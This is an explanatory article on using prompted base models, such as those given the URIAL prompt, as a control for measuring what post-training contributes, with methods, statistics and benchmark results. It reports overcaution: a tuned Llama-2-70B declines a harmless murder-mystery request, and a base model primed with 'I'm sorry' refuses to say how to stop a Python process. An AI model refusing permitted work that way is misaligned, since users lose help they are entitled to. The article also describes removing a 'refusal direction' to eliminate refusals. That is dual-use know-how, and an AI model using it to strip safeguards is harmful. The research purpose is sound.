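# Prompted Base Models as a Control for the Effects of Post-Training

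## Base models, tuned assistants and the use of prompts

A prompted base model is a language model that has had no training as an assistant and acts as one only because of the text placed before the user's question. Researchers use it as a control, comparing it with an assistant trained from the same model to find out how much of the assistant's behavior needed that extra training.

### From text prediction to assistant

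Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a model on web pages, textbooks, academic papers and program code to give a high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. Some developers end pretraining with a smaller, cleaner set of data, often mathematics and code, and the result still counts as a base model. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) stress in *Position* that the training target is a plausible continuation. The model gives correct or helpful answers only where they happen to be plausible.

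Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern by turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on answers that contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pretraining, except that only the answer tokens count toward the loss. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. The last two steps work on whole answers and also push the model away from bad ones, which imitating good examples cannot do directly.

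Developers have since added another kind of reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on something a program can check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is right. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the effects of the stages roughly as follows: fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format and the basis of instruction following, preference training mostly shapes style, and training with checkable rewards raises performance in fields such as mathematics. "Tuned model" here means the final assistant, whatever mix of these stages produced it.

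Before a question reaches a tuned model, software always wraps it in a chat template, a fixed layout of special tokens that mark who is speaking. A typical input starts with a marker for the system role, followed by the system prompt, which describes the assistant's role and rules. Next come a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that closes the turn. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces its own end-of-turn token. In fine-tuning data, the text after the assistant's marker is always a successful answer, and the markers are not expected to occur in the pretraining data. They therefore become an unambiguous signal that a good answer comes next, and a base model has no equivalent.

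### What a base model does with a bare question

Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continuing the unfinished line "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly names George W. Bush, then runs on through the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law, an international convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, also correctly names Bush, but it adds only the dates of his two terms and stops.

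A base model given a direct request may not answer it at all. In an example from OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It instead wrote four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) attributes this to the training text, in which many web pages list related questions with no answers below them, so another question is a reasonable guess at what follows.

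*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that base models do with a user's question: repeat it, add further questions, supply background on the topic, or answer it in a way people do not like, for instance incoherently. Chan and colleagues add that good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers and then explain the mistake, so a base model continuing the word "Answer:" after a multiple-choice question may choose a wrong option because that is consistent with its training data. A poor answer to a question given without other context is therefore weak evidence about what the model knows.

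Han tested the base version of Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters on 300 open-ended prompts, without giving it any help. Han then used GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI assistant. The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons.

### How a prompt makes an assistant of it

The remedy relies on in-context learning, the ability of a model to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts better. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the best-known form with a list that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" and a blank. The model learns the relation from the pairs and applies it to the new word without any change to its weights. Lampinen and colleagues also count the use of instructions and role descriptions as in-context learning. Even a base model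 translates better when the text says that the translator is masterful.

For an assistant, the prompt needs a description of the role and a few exemplars, which are sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. A minimal prompt, with answer labels like those Han used, could run as follows (in practice each question starts on a new line):

> Below, a helpful and honest assistant answers questions from the public. It answers clearly and admits when it does not know. Question: Why does bread go stale? Here's an example answer: After baking, the starch in the loaf slowly forms crystals again, and the crumb turns firm. Freezing slows this down a great deal, but a refrigerator speeds it up. Question: How can I read my neighbor's email? Here's an example answer: I can't help you get into someone else's account. If you are worried about your neighbor, try knocking on the door or calling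 a relative. Question: Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. Here's an example answer:

The first two sentences are the system prompt, written as ordinary text because a base model has no special marker for one. Two exemplars follow, one of them a polite refusal. The user's request comes last, with its answer left blank. Every earlier question in the document has an answer below it, so the model is now likely to continue with a short, clear explanation rather than another list of requests.

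Prompting a base model changes its input and leaves its weights fixed. Let *q* be the question, *C* the prompt and θ the weights of the base model. The bare base model samples its answer *a* from *P*(*a* | *q*; θ), and the prompted base model samples it from *P*(*a* | *C*, *q*; θ). The tuned model samples from *P*(*a* | *T*(*q*); β), where β denotes the weights after post-training and *T*(*q*) is the question inside the chat template. In-context alignment means getting assistant behavior through the choice of *C* alone.

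A base model has not learned to end its turn, so after a good answer it will probably write "Question:" and invent another question. Researchers therefore set a stop sequence, a string at which the software cuts off generation. Han used "Question:" at the start of a line, together with a limit of 1,000 tokens.

Studies use different decoding settings, the rules by which software chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. The model gives each token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software chooses that token with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature near 0, the software always takes the top token, and at higher temperatures it chooses less likely ones more often. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and a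 value of 1 turns it off. Han sampled at a temperature of 0.7, while Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 with a repetition penalty of 1.15.

Adding a prompt raised the Llama-2 base model's win rate from 11.4% to 78.4%. For each question, Han's method retrieved a new set of exemplars, 9.4 on average, from a pool of 9,716 questions with answers. Meta's tuned version of the model, which Han estimates was trained on three million examples, won 84.1% of its comparisons. GPT-4 was the only judge, so the win rates reflect GPT-4's judgments, but a 67-point gain with no change to the weights is hard to attribute to the judge.

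The imitation is less reliable than the average suggests. When Han asked the prompted model for a brutal, swearing roast of the user and sampled several responses, some politely declined and others were plainly insulting. The exemplars retrieved for that request included both refusals and ordinary compliance, and Han suspects that the model sometimes followed one kind and sometimes the other.

Lin and colleagues instead used the same exemplars for every question. Their prompt, URIAL, has become the best known of its kind. It is 1,011 tokens long and contains a system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama-2's chat version, and three exemplars. The exemplar questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can lawfully get a confession, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The first two answers open with a greeting and go through numbered points. In the third,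 the assistant declines, offers some sympathy, and suggests talking to someone trustworthy or going to the authorities. On Lin and colleagues' own test, strong base models with this prompt scored as well as their tuned counterparts or slightly better.

### Where the comparison came from

The prompted base model entered alignment research as a baseline. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied how helpful, honest and harmless prompting alone could make a model. Two of them, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote 14 fictional conversations totaling 4,600 words, without much polish and before they had built any tests. The conversations contained no refusals of dangerous requests, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behavior. The group left completely unprompted models out of the human comparisons because they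 would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or produced the stop sequence. The group also trained models to behave without the prompt as they had behaved with it, a method it named context distillation.

A year later Ouyang and colleagues used a prompted GPT-3 as one of the baselines for InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Prompting narrowed the gap but came far from closing it. OpenAI then described post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and said it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

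In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated this intuition as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment shows the model which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference training. Human raters judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, which is impressive for so few examples, though they preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57%. Because GPT-4 came from a different base model, the comparison cannot isolate the effects of post-training.

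If training on 1,000 examples has such a large effect, putting a handful in the prompt might achieve much of the same effect, and the prompting studies by Han and by Lin and colleagues appeared within the same year. Lin and colleagues also examined the effect of post-training token by token. They had a tuned Llama-2 answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the base model ranked the tuned model's token at each position. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The models diverged mostly on tokens of style, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals. But the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had started, and the divergence was greatest at the beginning of an answer. Prompting is a harder test because the base model has to begin the answer itself.

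Later work was less favorable to the hypothesis. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on a wider range of base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* and found that most of them trailed their tuned counterparts. Lambert rejects the hypothesis outright, arguing that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changes more than format, since it can teach a base model to reason at length and then score higher on a whole range of reasoning tests. The dispute is partly about definitions, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that undefined terms have let supporters and critics argue past each other. An experiment comparing the two models doesn't have to settle what "superficial" means to answer the narrower question of how much of the tuned model's behavior the prompted base model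 reproduces.

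## What a match or a gap between the two models shows

### Raw gaps and matched gaps

Researchers compare a tuned model with its prompted base model by measuring how often each one shows a behavior, such as refusing a harmful request or admitting that it does not know an answer. This rate is *r*(*w*, *f*, *C*), where *w* denotes the weights, *f* the format and *C* the prompt. As before, θ are the base model's weights and β are the tuned model's.

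The raw gap leaves each model in its native format, the one people normally use it in. The tuned model gets its chat template and no exemplars, while the base model gets plain text with the prompt:

raw gap = *r*(β, chat template, no exemplars) − *r*(θ, plain text, *C*)

The matched gap gives both models the same text:

matched gap = *r*(β, plain text, *C*) − *r*(θ, plain text, *C*)

If the questions, decoding settings and scoring stay the same, only the weights differ in the matched gap, so post-training must account for it. In the raw gap, the format and the prompt differ too. Subtracting the matched gap from the raw gap cancels the base model's term and leaves *r*(β, chat template, no exemplars) − *r*(β, plain text, *C*), which is how much the tuned model's behavior changes between the two inputs.

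The raw gap and the matched gap can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Researchers ask 200 questions about people who do not exist and count how often each model answers "I don't know" or the equivalent. The prompt contains two exemplars, one of which gives such an answer. The tuned model in its chat template does so on 72% of the questions, and the prompted base model on 64%. The raw gap of 8 points suggests that the prompt does nearly everything that post-training does. When the researchers give the tuned model the same plain-text prompt, its rate rises to 90%. The matched gap is then 26 points, which suggests that post-training matters a great deal.

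Both calculations are correct. The exemplars also help the tuned model, but it doesn't get them in the raw comparison. A developer deciding whether a prompt could replace post-training would want the raw gap, since it compares the two products as people would use them. Anyone asking what post-training did to the weights needs the matched gap. If the tuned model handled plain text badly, the raw gap could instead be large and the matched gap near zero.

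Some papers acknowledge that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of post-training. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" Words like "consciousness" and "existence" each appeared in 25% to 34% of the tuned model's answers, but in fewer than about 9% of the base model's. The base model could not parse the chat template and got plain prompts, so, as they acknowledge, the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) ran base and tuned coding agents under different protocols, so it calls the result descriptive.

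Giving both models the same prompt also has a drawback, because it takes the tuned model out of the format it was trained in. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) deliberately used identical prompts for base and tuned models, then acknowledged that this might be unfair to the tuned ones and retested 21 of them in their own templates. A study can also vary weights and format separately, as *As a Language Model* (2026) does by comparing base with tuned models and switching the template on and off.

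The scoring rule needs as much care as the prompt. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts final answers from a model's output, and the same output's accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A base model and a tuned model often format their answers differently, so a filter that suits only one of them can create a gap by itself.

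### Sufficiency and actual cause

If the prompted base model matches the tuned model, then pretraining plus that prompt is enough to produce the behavior at that rate. But the tuned model never saw the prompt, and it may have acquired the behavior in another way.

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal representations of models that answered the same questions after either being given examples in the prompt or being fine-tuned. The two methods often improve performance by similar amounts, but they produced very different internal structures. In the second half of the network, the fine-tuned models represented the identity of the answer more distinctly.

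A base model can even match a tuned model without having the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and most of the models usually completed them correctly with "Sam made dinner." They then changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Most of the models just as readily completed the prompt with "Ann had lunch." These models were completing a pattern of names and phrases, whether or not the argument was valid. On a test with only valid arguments, they could have matched a tuned model that reasons.

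Evidence of how the tuned model actually arrives at its answers has to come from something other than this comparison, such as the model's internal workings. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located the attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, through which a user's stated opinion affects the answer. The same heads already did this in the base model. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the tuned model, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing mechanism.

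What a match shows also depends on how much the prompt contributes to it. A prompt that listed the answer to every test question would produce a perfect match and show almost nothing about pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures this contribution as the length in bits of the shortest program with which a given model reaches a given score. The program may contain a prompt, training data or extra weights. Without any of these, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest model to 72.2%. A program that short cannot contain much arithmetic, so most of the skill must have come from pretraining.

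Post-training still made the skill much easier to access. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score on these problems, whereas the post-trained version gained almost nothing from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Part of this difference may come from the post-training data, which included the test's training questions.

A shortfall supports a much weaker conclusion than a match does. It shows only that this prompt failed. Showing that the base model lacks the behavior would require ruling out every other prompt, which nobody can do by trying them one at a time. Similarly, nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so any program researchers find gives only an upper limit on that length. Chan and colleagues add that a base model may not be attempting the task at all, which they call the instruction-following confound. Exemplars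 are one remedy, but the model may then copy their format or mix of labels without attempting the task.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, give an example of a shortfall that disappears. The base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of a set of competition math problems, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. When they fixed the first two tokens of the base model's response (a period with two line breaks, then the word "Okay") and let the model generate the rest, it solved 78%. Those tokens contain no worked example or instruction to reason, but without them the 33-point gap would have looked like new abilities from reinforcement learning.

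Wang and colleagues also collected evidence on what actually caused the gain. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the two models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens. When the base model continued openings written by the trained model, it reached the trained model's accuracy. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning achieved much of its gain by making a useful opening more likely. However, they cover only models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for another base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Either that model lacks the skill or their search missed the right opening.

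### The best prompt or a typical one

The result of the control depends heavily on which prompt the base model gets. Let *S* be a set of reasonable prompts. The best-prompt version uses the maximum of *r*(θ, plain text, *C*) over all *C* in *S*, and the typical-prompt version uses the average. These two values would differ greatly for Olmo-3-7B, since opening the response with "Problem" instead of "Okay" lowered the share of math problems it solved to 6.3%.

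Wang and colleagues distinguish what a model can do, which is tested by the best prompt, from what it is likely to do, which is tested by a typical prompt. Post-training might raise average performance considerably without raising the maximum, which would be a real contribution even without a new ability. Results from only the best prompt cannot reveal this improvement, and results from only a typical prompt may make it look like a new ability.

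A search can miss the best possible prompt. Wang and colleagues started from 20 likely openings, sampled answers to 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most. They did not need the correct answers to do this, and the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings they tried. Choosing a prompt by its test score would inflate the base model's result.

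Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, estimate how much a search has missed. They break prompts into small units that each change a model's behavior, then apply a method ecologists use to count species. If repeated sampling finds *k* different units, *f*₁ of them once and *f*₂ twice, the estimated total is *k* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)). With invented counts of 40 units, 10 seen once and 5 seen twice, the estimate is 47.5, so seven or eight remain. They then extend a curve of performance against the number of units to guess how much the missing units would add. The estimate covers only what their sampling methods could eventually find and leaves out features, such as tone, that do not break into units.

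The matched gap may be unfair to the tuned model, because a prompt chosen to suit the base model may not suit the tuned one. Researchers can instead search the same set of prompts with equal effort for each model and compare their best scores. The two prompts may then differ, but the selection no longer favors one model.

### What counts as equal

Two models can have equal averages and still behave differently. For example, if both refuse half of a set of requests on average, one might refuse the dangerous half every time, while the other refuses each request half the time.

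Singh compared models with compressed copies of themselves, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Of 1,707 comparisons, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, and in 128 of those the two versions got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17.17% went from wrong to right. A prompted base model and its tuned counterpart are much less alike than these pairs, so an equal average can hide more disagreement between them.

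Requiring the two models to agree on every item is a stricter test, and sometimes too strict. When a tuned model samples its answers, some will differ from one run to the next, so a fair target is for the base model to match the tuned model as often as two runs of the tuned model match each other. Comparing whole distributions of answers avoids this problem and can reveal differences that comparing top answers would miss. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that tuned models predicted people's responses less well than their base models did in almost every pair. One possible explanation it considers is that tuned models produce less varied output. If so, the most common answer could stay the same while less common ones disappeared.

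Equal averages are enough to support a claim about how often a behavior occurs. To claim that a prompt reproduces the tuned model's behavior, researchers need to show that the two models agree on individual items, or at least on each relevant type of item.

A statistically insignificant gap does not show that the models are equal, whichever standard researchers choose. In the invented test of 200 questions, the raw gap was 8 points. Suppose that only the tuned model admitted ignorance on 48 questions and only the base model did on 32. This difference falls short of the usual significance threshold, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the data are compatible with either no gap or a large one.

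An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. Researchers first declare a margin *m*, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, which amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and *m*. In the example that interval runs from about 1 to 15 points, so a claim of equality within 5 points fails. Singh gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero:

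*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* / *m*)²

Here *d* is the share of items on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 40% of items, the test needs about 990 items for a margin of 5 points and nearly 6,200 for a margin of 2 points. The formula applies to items that a model either passes or fails. Singh offers an adaptation for graded answers but has not validated it.

The margin needs its own justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data support instead of choosing one. In the invented example, that margin would be about 15 points. The introspection study had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial difference statistically significant, so significance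 alone would have been a poor guide there too.

### A base model that refuses only after seeing a refusal

A base model may comply with harmful requests when its exemplars are all ordinary questions, but refuse them once the prompt includes a refusal, as URIAL's does. That exemplar supplies the idea of refusing and the words for it, but a single refusal to help torture a friend doesn't specify which other requests to refuse. If the model then refuses to help with stalking but still explains how to kill a Python process, it must be using what it learned in pretraining to distinguish the two requests. If it refuses the Python question as well, it may only be copying the exemplar.

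A score on harmful requests alone cannot separate these possibilities, so the test also needs harmless requests, preferably ones that sound harmful. Wang and colleagues used 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording. When they started Olmo-3-7B's response with "I'm sorry", the model refused both kinds, including harmless questions such as how to stop a Python process. The "Okay" opening that had helped with math made its refusals more selective and closer to those of the tuned versions. With that opening, 0.2% of its responses to unsafe prompts were harmful, compared with 42.4% when the punctuation and spacing around "Okay" were different.

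If the prompted base model matches the tuned one on both kinds of request, pretraining plus one refusal in the prompt is enough to produce selective refusal. The base model's earlier compliance shows only that it did not refuse by default under the other prompt, not that it was unable to refuse.

Many base models also refuse when the prompt contains no example of a refusal. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested three of them with no exemplars. On average they refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their tuned counterparts refused 90% and 3%. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that models with only pretraining refused 15% to 48% of harmful requests. A commenter on the LessWrong post tried an older base model, Pythia 12B, which refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used simple "User" and "Assistant" labels. With a system prompt that described a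 helpful and polite assistant but gave no example of a refusal, it refused all of them, though often by claiming to be incapable. Some base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot text in their pretraining data, but one of the three in the post, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained only on data that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests.

To examine how the models refuse, the post also computed a "refusal direction", the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B nearly eliminated their refusals, and the direction taken from each tuned model also worked in its base model. For these two, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built. Removing the direction did not stop the base LLaMA 1 from refusing,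 although it worked on the tuned version. The base model's refusals were also short and blunt, while the tuned model gave long moral explanations. For that pair, even identical refusal rates would be poor evidence of how the tuned model came to refuse.

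## Open-ended answers graded by another model

Most requests to an assistant, such as to write a cover letter or explain inflation, have no single correct answer, so researchers often have a stronger model score each response. The study that introduced URIAL used this method and produced some of the most favorable results for prompted base models.

### The URIAL prompt and its test

The URIAL prompt is laid out like a document with headings. The system prompt, under "# Instruction", introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with questions under "# Query:" and answers under "# Answer:". Under its rules, answers should be helpful, honest, well-structured, detailed and engaging in tone. They must not contain harmful or false content, and the assistant may reject some controversial topics. The three exemplars come next, starting with the refusal, and the user's question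 goes under a final "# Query:" heading.

Lin and colleagues wrote the exemplar answers in the style of ChatGPT. In the two ordinary answers, each numbered point begins with a short topic, and a summary comes at the end. Because the prompt never changes, software can process it once and reuse the result for every question.

Their test has 1,000 questions from existing collections. Of these, 800 are ordinary requests: 420 from AlpacaEval (a set of general instructions), 300 from the LIMA study, and 80 from MT-Bench (a set that includes mathematics and coding). GPT-4 graded the answers to these from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and gave a short reason for each score. The other 200 are harmful requests, and ChatGPT graded the answers to these for safety on the same scale. The overall score is the plain average of the six aspects.

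Several of these aspects reward presentation. An answer gets a 5 for engagement if it sounds human-like and a 1 if it sounds robotic or boring. The clarity score depends on how well the answer is structured, and the depth score on how detailed it is. URIAL's system prompt includes instructions for all three qualities in nearly the same words, while the recommended system prompt for the tuned version of Llama-2 mentions neither structure nor detail. The prompted base models' instructions therefore matched the grading criteria better.

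Lin and colleagues checked the graders against human annotators. The annotators approved 94.1% of the reasons GPT-4 gave, and when they chose between two answers, they agreed with the model-based judgments 87.8% of the time.

### The scores

The main results cover three base models, each with the three-exemplar URIAL prompt, and their tuned counterparts:

| Model | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average |
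|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 4.57 | 4.89 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 4.36 | 4.87 | 4.29 | 3.89 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, prompted | 4.72 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B, tuned | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
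| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

The prompted Mistral-7B beat its tuned version on every aspect, and the prompted Llama-2-70B beat its tuned version on every aspect except safety. The tuned Llama-2-7B scored higher overall than its prompted base model, but almost entirely because of safety. On the other five aspects, the tuned model averaged 4.36 and the prompted base model 4.34.

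Human annotators also compared answers to 100 of the questions and judged most pairs to be ties. They preferred the prompted Mistral-7B in 20.0% of cases and the tuned version in 8.9%. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 16.5% and 8.4%. These results support the claim that the prompted models were at least as good as the tuned ones on this test, though their lead comes from a small share of the answers.

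The research institute AI2, which hosts the project's code, published head-to-head results on the full AlpacaEval set. The prompted Mistral-7B base model beat the tuned version on depth in 42.6% of comparisons and lost in 37.8%. On factuality, 73.0% of comparisons were ties, and the tuned version won slightly more of the rest, 14.7% to 12.3%. The prompted Llama-2-70B base model won and lost 9.4% of comparisons each on factuality, but led clearly on helpfulness, depth and engagement.

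Some of that advantage came from the tuned models' faults. When asked for a good twist in a murder mystery, the tuned Llama-2-70B declined to promote "harmful or illegal activities" and suggested a scavenger hunt. GPT-4 gave that answer a 1 for helpfulness and gave the prompted base model's list of ten twists a 5. The tuned Mistral-7B answered incorrectly that Facebook had not changed its corporate name, while the prompted base model answered correctly. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can make a model lose knowledge it gained in pretraining. One example is weak evidence for that, and the AlpacaEval results show no general loss of factual accuracy in the tuned Mistral-7B.

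### Plain, retrieved and styled exemplars

Lin and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B other prompts. With only the headings for query and answer and no exemplars, it averaged 2.90. Exemplars with short, plain answers raised the average to 3.18. Retrieving the most similar questions and answers from a pool of 800,000 raised it to 3.72, compared with URIAL's 4.33. More than half of URIAL's lead over retrieval comes from safety, on which the model scored only 2.17 with retrieved exemplars. On the other five aspects, URIAL averaged 4.34 and retrieval averaged 4.03.

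Han had found a similar benefit from retrieval. The base model's win rate fell from 78.4% with retrieved exemplars to 62.9% with a similar number drawn at random from the same pool. Han concluded that exemplars should suit the individual question. The URIAL result doesn't contradict this, since retrieved exemplars beat plain ones in both studies and Han never tried a fixed set written for style. It does show that a few carefully written exemplars can make up for being off-topic, at least when used with the system prompt.

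### How the safety score depends on the prompt

Safety changed more than any other aspect. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with no exemplars, 1.97 with plain ones and 4.29 with URIAL, which includes one refusal. An eight-exemplar version with a second safety exemplar scored 4.97, close to the tuned model's 5.00. Scores on the other five aspects fell slightly, and helpfulness went from 4.22 to 4.08. These scores would have fallen much further if the model had started refusing everything, so the extra refusals must have been mostly of harmful requests.

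The refusal exemplars may not account for the whole rise, because URIAL also adds the system prompt, with its rules about harmful content. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 with neither rules nor exemplars, and 4.88 with the rules and a single exemplar, the one about renewable energy. That prompt permits refusals but contains no example of one.

Smaller models seem to need the refusal example more. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used most of the same test questions, with GPT-4o as the grader. URIAL's system prompt alone gave Llama-2-7B a safety score of 2.24. Three ordinary exemplars designed for *RIDE* raised it to 2.81, and a set with two ordinary exemplars and one refusal raised it to 4.45. For Mistral-7B, switching from the first set to the second raised safety less, from 4.13 to 4.89.

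The safety score of a third base model, OLMo-7B, rose only from 1.79 to 2.69. Hua and colleagues had to cut parts of its exemplars because it accepts just 2,048 tokens, which may have lowered its score. Still, its score with URIAL was almost the same, 2.70. Since similar prompts affected the three models differently, refusing evidently depends on what each model learned in pretraining as well as on the exemplar.

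Base models can refuse without an exemplar, as the 48% average in *Base LLMs refuse too* showed. Llama-2-7B's score of 1.57 looks low by comparison, since it means that at most about 14% of the answers could have been fully safe. However, the two tests used different models and scoring rules. The forum post counted answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot", while ChatGPT graded Llama-2-7B's answers on whether their content was harmful. The labels may also have mattered, because Lin and colleagues' bare template never mentioned an assistant. One commenter on the post guessed that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

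Evidence from inside the models also suggests that pretraining alone can teach refusal. *SafeEvo* isolated a circuit with under 1% of the parameters in models that had only been pretrained. The circuit by itself refused every harmful request in a new set, while the rest of the model refused none. The choice of pretraining data also matters. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that a standard base model gave harmful completions to 44% of unsafe prompts, against 11% for one whose pretraining was designed for safety. A harmless completion may also be nonsense or a change of subject, so these figures don't measure refusal rates.

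The increase from 1.57 to 4.97 came from the prompt alone, so it is weak evidence about whether Llama-2-7B needed post-training to be able to refuse. Post-training made safe answers the default, without examples in the input, and a control that starts with an example of a refusal cannot measure the value of that default. A fair report of a safety comparison has to include the parts of the prompt that deal with refusing.

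### Nine pairs on MT-Bench

Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models with their tuned versions on MT-Bench alone. It has 80 opening questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The scores for the opening questions were:

| Base model | Prompted with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 |
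| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 |

The tuned model led in seven of the nine pairs, by 1.14 points on average. The prompted base model led in the other two, by 0.24 and 0.18. Over 80 questions, a lead of 0.18 is about 14 points in total, which different scores on a few answers could reverse. On the follow-up questions, the tuned model led in all nine pairs.

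Poor prompting by skeptics is unlikely to explain these scores, since seven of the nine for prompted base models came from AI2's own repository. The version of URIAL that Zhao and colleagues print also suits MT-Bench better than the original does. It drops the refusal and the safety rules, and its exemplars cover renewable energy, a word problem about hair clips and how to deep-fry a turkey.

### Why the two studies differ

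The two studies agree on which model won in each pair they share. In both, the prompted base model did better than the tuned model for Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, and worse for Llama-2-7B. Zhao and colleagues reached a conclusion less favorable to prompted base models mainly because they added six pairs, and the tuned model won in all of them.

Most of the added pairs are newer, and their tuned versions are much better. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned score rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while the prompted base model's score rose by only 0.10. From the first version of Mistral-7B to the second, the tuned score rose by 0.75 and the prompted score fell by 0.50. The first tuned Mistral-7B was a weak model to compare against. Lin and colleagues list it as having only supervised fine-tuning, and Hua and colleagues suspect that it never had dedicated alignment training.

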